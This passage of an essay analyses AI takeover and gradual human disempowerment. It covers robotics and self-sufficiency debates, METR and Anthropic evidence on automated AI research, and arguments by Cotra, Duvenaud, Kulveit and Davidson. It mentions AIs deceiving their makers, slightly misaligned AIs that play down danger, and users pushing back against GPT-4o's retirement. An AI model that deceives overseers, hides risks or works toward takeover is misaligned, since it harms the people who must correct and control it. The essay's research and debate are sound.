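Lee's first doubt is about robots' hands. Robots can dance, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which human hands judge with the help of a huge number of touch sensors. Cotra replied that thousands of humanoid robots already exist, and asked whether bad bodies or bad brains make them useless. She leans toward brains, which AI companies know how to improve. Clara Collier, who moderated, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that nobody yet has the sensors to collect the data a robot would need to learn touch. If Brooks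 is right, better brains won't be enough for a while. But Lee later weakened his own point by saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, for instance with bigger knobs.

Lee's argument about repair seems stronger. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year. If production started at 10,000 a year, roughly today's figure, factories would have made about 10 million robots after ten years, 5 million of them in the final year. About 5 million would be at work if each robot lasted one year, but only about 100,000 if each broke beyond repair after a week.

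Even the doubling is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and that most buyers today want humanoids for research or marketing. But it also finds that humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage, even though no one has yet invested much in automated production lines for humanoids.

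The two also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replied that companies will train AIs on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because chip factories can't keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. She also thought future AIs might be able to learn the job from textbooks and trial and error, even if they did it badly at first. Lee wasn't sure about the profits. He thought factories had probably automated most routine jobs already and kept the remaining people to fix the machines when something went wrong. Still, his thought experiment removes the experts before anyone has learned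 from them, which is less of a problem if automation happens gradually.

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with specialized machines, hire people to do the rest and expand the whole operation. In his view, people would still climb telephone poles and crawl under floors, and someone would have to be at a particular mine in Chile when the robot there got stuck. The economics support his prediction. If a mine spends $100 million a year on wages, automating 99 percent of the work might save it $99 million. Automating the last 1 percent would save only another $1 million and could be far harder. But self-sufficiency requires automating that last 1 percent in every essential industry.

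Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but AI learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time, from training on a very broad range of material. If physical work follows the same pattern, no mine has to pay to automate its own last 1 percent, because the makers of a general robot can spread the cost across all their customers. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this could take decades of work on a different kind of technology, though he doesn't rule it out.

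Lee conceded that a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, an AI could in theory make all of a society's high-level decisions while people with cameras and earpieces did as it told them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. This may matter more for takeover. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and when Cotra asked whether a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots, he said no. The number matters because once AIs need only thousands of people, or hundreds, a small group of defectors or coerced workers could keep them going. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people.

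Cotra and Lee agreed on much of the evidence that would settle their dispute. Both would watch the number and capability of humanoid robots. Cotra would also track the quality of robot hands, and would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. Lee puts more weight on cost and ease of repair. A boom in humanoids, even mediocre ones, would persuade him he was wrong, but a boom in specialized robots would not, since he expects those to keep needing people. Cotra would count any kind of automation as evidence. She would like someone to map every step of AI production and count how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs.

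### The evidence so far

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and where Cotra now works, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a software task would take a human expert if the model succeeds at it half the time. In January, when the best model's time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast was that the best would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66. In March, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative and that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

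Long time horizons matter for adequacy because most big projects may be bundles of shorter ones. If so, agents that can reliably do two weeks' work might run a project of any size, with some agents dividing up the work for others. Cotra doubted this would fully work, since people do better when they understand the whole project, and splitting a six-month project cleanly might take two months. But she could no longer point to a solid trend that ruled out full automation of AI R&D in 2026, and stood by the 10 percent chance she had given it in January.

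Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by August, AIs were reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Several had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none had come close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favors AI.

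Redwood Research's post describes something like a small test of adequacy. AI agents working largely alone on big software projects completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. They made less progress on a hard AI research problem, between a few days' and a little over a week's worth, mostly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them. The author still picked the research problem and, for the software projects, spent an hour or two writing instructions and had to remind the agents to keep going.

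Scores on separate tasks are even weaker evidence of what would happen without people. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that AI's economic effects stayed small even after models did well on GDPval. Experts wrote those tasks and judged the results, and defining tasks and judging results is a large part of what people do at work.

The best evidence about research comes from inside the AI companies. In September, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. But Claude worked under human supervision, and we can infer little from the share of work it led about how much would get done without people. If everything depended on one step in the other 74 percent that only people could do, output without them would be zero. Output could also be much higher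 than 26 percent of its current level if people were still doing work that Claude could have led.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at speed instead. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

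This gives a rough idea of one half of the parity test. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 50 units to 100 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would still make about 60 units without AI, or fewer, since AI was already helping in the earlier period. At 60, Anthropic would be at parity only if its AIs could make more than 60 units without people. METR's estimate doesn't cover how much AIs could do without people. In the spring, Cotra thought that agents left to do AI research alone would probably get stuck within weeks. She also warned that adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would bother to hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

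Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and much of that evidence was ambiguous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but said they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Asking employees isn't a reliable substitute. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because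 of the sample size and how the company framed the questions.

All of these figures concern research. On production, Cotra had only her own guess of tens of millions of people to go on.

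## Losing influence without a takeover

Some danger would remain even if every AI followed its orders exactly. Cotra pointed out in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* (2023) that alignment in her narrow sense isn't enough to make AI good for the world. If Google had perfectly aligned AIs, it could have them sell its customers' private data or censor videos that criticize Xi Jinping, and they would do so as readily as they would balance the load on its servers.

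In that example someone gives a bad order, but other researchers worry that people could lose their say over the future even if nobody does. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that catastrophe would begin with a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. He thought machine learning would make people much better at getting whatever they can measure, which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". A police force might reduce the number of reported crimes every year without making anyone safer, for instance by discouraging reports. If most institutions worked like this, the figures would keep improving while people lost their ability to shape the future. But Christiano was describing what could happen if people failed to build AIs that try to do what they want.

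In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Duvenaud and three colleagues argued that people could lose control even after solving that problem. They called this danger gradual disempowerment. The economy, culture and states depend on human participation, and as AI replaced it, people would lose their influence over all three without any coordinated seizure of power.

### Why institutions serve people

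According to their argument, people have some explicit control over institutions because they can vote and take their money elsewhere. But institutions also need people's labor and thought. Even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers, as Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours. He thinks people's explicit control over governments is already weak, and that governments have treated people well mostly because they need them. In his view, Western states have treated their citizens well for 200 or 300 years largely because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

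AI would then remove the need for people, for the competitive reasons Cotra gives. If she is wrong about those reasons, the rest of this argument fails too.

The next premise is that people's explicit control weakens once they are no longer needed. This needs some defense because people who lose their jobs keep their votes. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to keep humans in charge, then find no workable way to slow automation, disappointing voters each time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an outcome in which people keep their votes and formal authority, but actual power has moved to processes that operate without regard to their interests. The paper argues that this could happen but does not test it.

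Finally, losses of influence over the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. People without wages have less to spend on culture they like or on political campaigns. Culture made mostly by machines could persuade them that handing over more power is right. A state that no longer needed them could take away whatever income they still had.

Culture is the least familiar part of this. In the past, a culture that made its members unproductive or childless tended to die out with them. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex. Once machines do the work, a society could adopt ideas that are terrible for people and still grow. Duvenaud sees an early sign of AI's cultural influence in what happened when OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o in 2025. So many users had formed intense relationships with the model that the company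 backed down. Those users didn't lose any power, since they got what they wanted, but they were campaigning for an AI to receive more resources.

Tom Davidson replied to the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He later asked why the three domains, if they start out good, wouldn't reinforce one another to stay good. Rich citizens could pay for culture that suits them and elect governments that protect their wealth. It's a fair question, because feedback loops can amplify a change in either direction. Something has to start the decline, most likely the loss of wages and of the bargaining power that comes with work.

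### A state that no longer needs its citizens

A hypothetical government collects $600 billion a year, nearly all of it from taxes on wages and on what workers buy, and relies on 200,000 soldiers. Confining everyone to their homes for a month might cost it $50 billion, so it would need a very good reason. After full automation, it collects $2 trillion a year from companies that run on AI and its army consists of robots, so confining everyone for a month would cost it almost nothing.

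A government that restricts what people can do might mean well. Duvenaud thinks Canada's public health officials would have preferred longer lockdowns during COVID-19, and that the government ended them because it needed people back at work. When forest fires threatened New Brunswick in 2025, the province banned walks in the woods but let industry keep operating there.

Citizens would also find it harder to fight back. Strikes would achieve nothing if nobody needed the strikers' labor. Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine rule drove to the capital and honked for weeks, but in an automated economy they would have no trucks. Today, someone who goes on the radio claiming to be the new president has to win over the soldiers, and anyone who knows a soldier can call to check the claim. The few people who control a robot army's software wouldn't have to convince anybody.

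People could lose political influence even without a tyrant. If most people lived on a universal basic income, paid regularly by the state to everyone, politics would be almost the only way to increase their income, and Duvenaud expects many to become full-time activists. States can tolerate protest now partly because most protesters have to go to work. If 30 or 40 percent of the population could block roads all day, he thinks any governing party would have to restrict protest or see the state collapse.

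Wiblin doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to force a prime minister to take away people's freedoms. The theory of how such rivalry affects citizens is also unsettled. At a 2025 conference that Duvenaud helped organize, one speaker described how competition between states limits what they can spend on welfare. Another participant had modeled two rival powers and found a stable outcome in which both still spent a lot on their citizens' welfare.

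Duvenaud also draws on a historical account in which Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because mass armies with muskets had begun to beat knights and poorly armed peasants. Prussia's elites tried to prevent this but failed. If competition once forced states to empower their people, it could later force them to stop.

Duvenaud says life "can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that even the worst governments have killed only a small fraction of their people. But the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years, even though the country depended on farm labor. The need for workers may protect a population from extinction but not from much else. Losing that protection would still be serious, but people may owe more of their present freedom to law and habit than Duvenaud suggests, and AI might not remove those.

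### Where Cotra and Duvenaud differ

Unlike Cotra's takeover scenario, Duvenaud's doesn't require AIs that seek power. Obedient AIs would still take people's jobs, and each company's AIs would faithfully help it compete with the others. Solving alignment in Cotra's narrow sense would prevent the takeover she fears but leave most of Duvenaud's problem unsolved.

Evidence that AIs were deceiving their makers would support Cotra's worry. Duvenaud would have reason to worry if governments were ceasing to depend on people for tax revenue and armies, even if no AI had ever misbehaved. But he admits that gradual disempowerment is hard to measure, and he compares people to a turkey that takes each day's feeding as evidence that the farmer is on its side. Some of his coauthors are trying to build an index of disempowerment. He suggested that they include rates of sexually transmitted disease, because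 a steep fall might mean people had retreated into virtual reality, though it might also mean that medicine had improved. The share of national income that goes to humans looks like a better measure, but it would become unreliable if AI-human hybrids claimed to be human in order to collect that income.

He doesn't reject Cotra's scenario. He thinks the likeliest future is one in which people gradually lose influence until much of the military is automated, and then a coup or an AI takeover removes what influence they have left. He put the chance that the world will have lost almost everything he values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. If he counted a thriving civilization of competing machines as a good outcome, his estimate would be only 5 or 10 percent. Someone who did count it as good could therefore share all his predictions and be far less alarmed.

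### Could a few people keep control?

In their essay on the "intelligence curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could put every government in the position of those that live off oil or minerals. Such governments tend to neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need, a pattern known as the "resource curse". In Saudi Arabia, Duvenaud says, a privileged class of princes' relatives hold make-work jobs, which they can expect to lose if they cause trouble. Norway, which had a strong democratic government, managed to share its oil wealth.

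Somebody is still in charge in both countries, though. Davidson accepts that AI could concentrate power in this way but doubts that everyone would lose it. Only a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment works, each of them could have a truthful, superintelligent assistant to warn them if they were about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to strike a deal. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AIs competed, then take charge of whatever those AIs had won. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

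Kulveit replied, in *Also very rough response*, that the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it more than they control it. Britain still collects customs in the king's name, as it did in the 13th century, but the king no longer has much say in how the government uses the money. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later monarchs gave up power partly to avoid the same fate, which sounds more like a few violent takeovers followed by surrenders.

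Kulveit's better argument is about whom a government's AIs would serve. If they are loyal to the president personally, the republic turns into a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. If they are loyal to the state, officials may end up approving whatever the AIs propose, leaving no human with real power. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AIs' goals, or why AIs loyal to the state wouldn't pursue its formal goals, such as protecting its people. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI does as it pleases. Leaders who wanted to cooperate might also fail to agree on how to split the gains.

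Davidson is probably right that a ruler with a loyal robot army would be very hard to push aside. That is little comfort to everyone else, and Davidson doesn't offer it as comfort. He concludes that gradual disempowerment is mainly a useful way to look at two familiar risks, misalignment and concentration of power.

This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says the argument works if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts among those wants tolerably well. If an aligned AI is instead one that does what humanity would want on reflection, he agrees that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment. Cotra's usage is much closer to the first meaning. But Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about the facts, because Davidson would worry far less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI even if AIs were aligned only in the first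 sense.

Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the scenario and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies, spread over several rival blocs, sell AIs that don't seek power but are slightly misaligned. Because using these AIs gives people an advantage, they come to believe that it's fine for AIs to spend resources on worthless projects, and they choose AIs that play down the danger. People who object use less AI and control a shrinking share of the world. However, Davidson doubts that AIs would stay slightly misaligned for long, since millions of superintelligent ones would be working on alignment.

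### Advisers, owners and pensioners

Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope. A loyal AI adviser could warn people that a policy would eventually take away their political rights, and help them organize against it. But he sees two problems. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as they did before the First World War. Governments also may not allow citizens to have AIs that are good at organizing protests, which would leave officials with AIs that do whatever they say and everyone else with restricted ones. The second problem seems worse, though a government that restricted its citizens' AIs early on would alert people while they still had jobs and could strike.

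Loyal AIs can also harm people other than their users. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a 2025 paper, simulated an AI assistant helping one person in a small grid world shared with a bystander. The bystander lost power in as many as 96 percent of the generated settings when the assistant worked out its user's goal and pursued it, and in as few as 27 percent when it tried to maximize its user's power to act. The paper also found that more capable assistants did not always do more harm. A grid world is much simpler than a country, but the result counts against the idea that everyone will be fine if each AI serves its own user.

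The user may lose control too. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI. It defines disempowerment as what the person could have achieved without the AI minus what they can expect to achieve with it, judged by the goals they started with. Someone who could have scored 60 alone but scores 80 with advice has a disempowerment of −20, which means they are better off. But they may now rely on the adviser so much that they would score only 40 without it. If the advice got worse and their score fell to 45, their disempowerment would be 15, and dismissing the adviser would lower their score further, to 40. Under the model's assumptions, what people can secure by their own choices declines as the adviser's influence grows, even if their goals never change. The model makes Duvenaud's worry precise for one person but doesn't show how likely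 it is.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, treats deference to them as harmful only if it distorts someone's view of reality, leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own, or has similar effects on what they do. The study connects this to the wider loss of human influence through competition. Teams of people and AIs might outcompete people working alone because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

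Davidson's economic objection is that people can live off what they own. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition among ever more AIs may push wages down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax anything above that. Kulveit answered that people would then depend more on the state to protect their property and pay their benefits. Davidson didn't see why, since property already depends completely on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf replied that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve.

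People also have to own the right assets to share in new wealth. England's aristocrats held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the wealth it created. In 2025 most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But another commenter noted that AIs face at least as many restrictions on investing as people do. This example therefore suggests that a few well-placed people would get most of the wealth, as Davidson argues.

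No country has yet had to look after a population that almost nobody needed, so existing cases are imperfect tests of whether people can be safe without being useful. Pensioners live on income they no longer work for, and politicians court them, but the people who support them still work, and most workers expect to draw a pension one day. Norway is an imperfect test as well, because most Norwegian adults have jobs.

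Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that people would resist losing influence. He argues that Kulveit and his coauthors include feedback that worsens this loss but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organized resistance. English textile workers, for example, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The workers AI displaces are often highly skilled and may be better at organizing than they were. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so he doubts that disempowerment would be uniform and global.

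Some conflict does seem likely, but it is less clear whether it would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Hollywood's writers, who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, had leverage because the studios still needed them. Resistance would probably work best early, before most people had felt the harm. Differences between countries would help only if the ones that automated more slowly could still compete with the faster ones.

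### What people could do about it

Kulveit and his coauthors wrote that no one had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud mostly hopes for better coordination. For example, rival countries might build an AI that all of them could inspect and trust to enforce an agreement. But AIs may find such tools easier to use than people do, and a bad agreement could last forever.

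He is also working on forecasting with several others, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT. They are training a language model only on text written before about 1930 to see how well it predicts the headlines of 1940. They then want to use the same method with a current model to predict the 2030s. Keeping later knowledge out of the old text is difficult. Leaders might accept costly measures more readily if an AI that all sides trusted predicted what would happen without those measures.

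Duvenaud expects governments to fight over the written principles that shape an AI's values, so he wants people to treat those principles as seriously as national constitutions. He would also like citizens to run AIs they physically own, if someone can find a way to stop those AIs from helping with terrorism. Drago and Laine's company, Workshop Labs, plans to train an AI on each customer's data and let the customer collect what it earns. Duvenaud advises the company but thinks the value of that data will eventually fall to zero, and he worries that the project could speed up the automation whose effects it is meant to soften.

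Not all of these remedies require people to keep making the decisions. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AIs, which might be less selfish and more competent than people. Duvenaud also expects that in a good future people would hand most decisions to AIs, provided they would approve of how the AIs had run things if the AIs asked them.

Davidson would leave most work on the problem until later, since a gradual danger gives people time to study it with the help of better AI. That makes sense for research, but less sense for anything people have to bargain for, such as a guaranteed share of the wealth AI creates, because they will have more bargaining power while employers and armies still need them.
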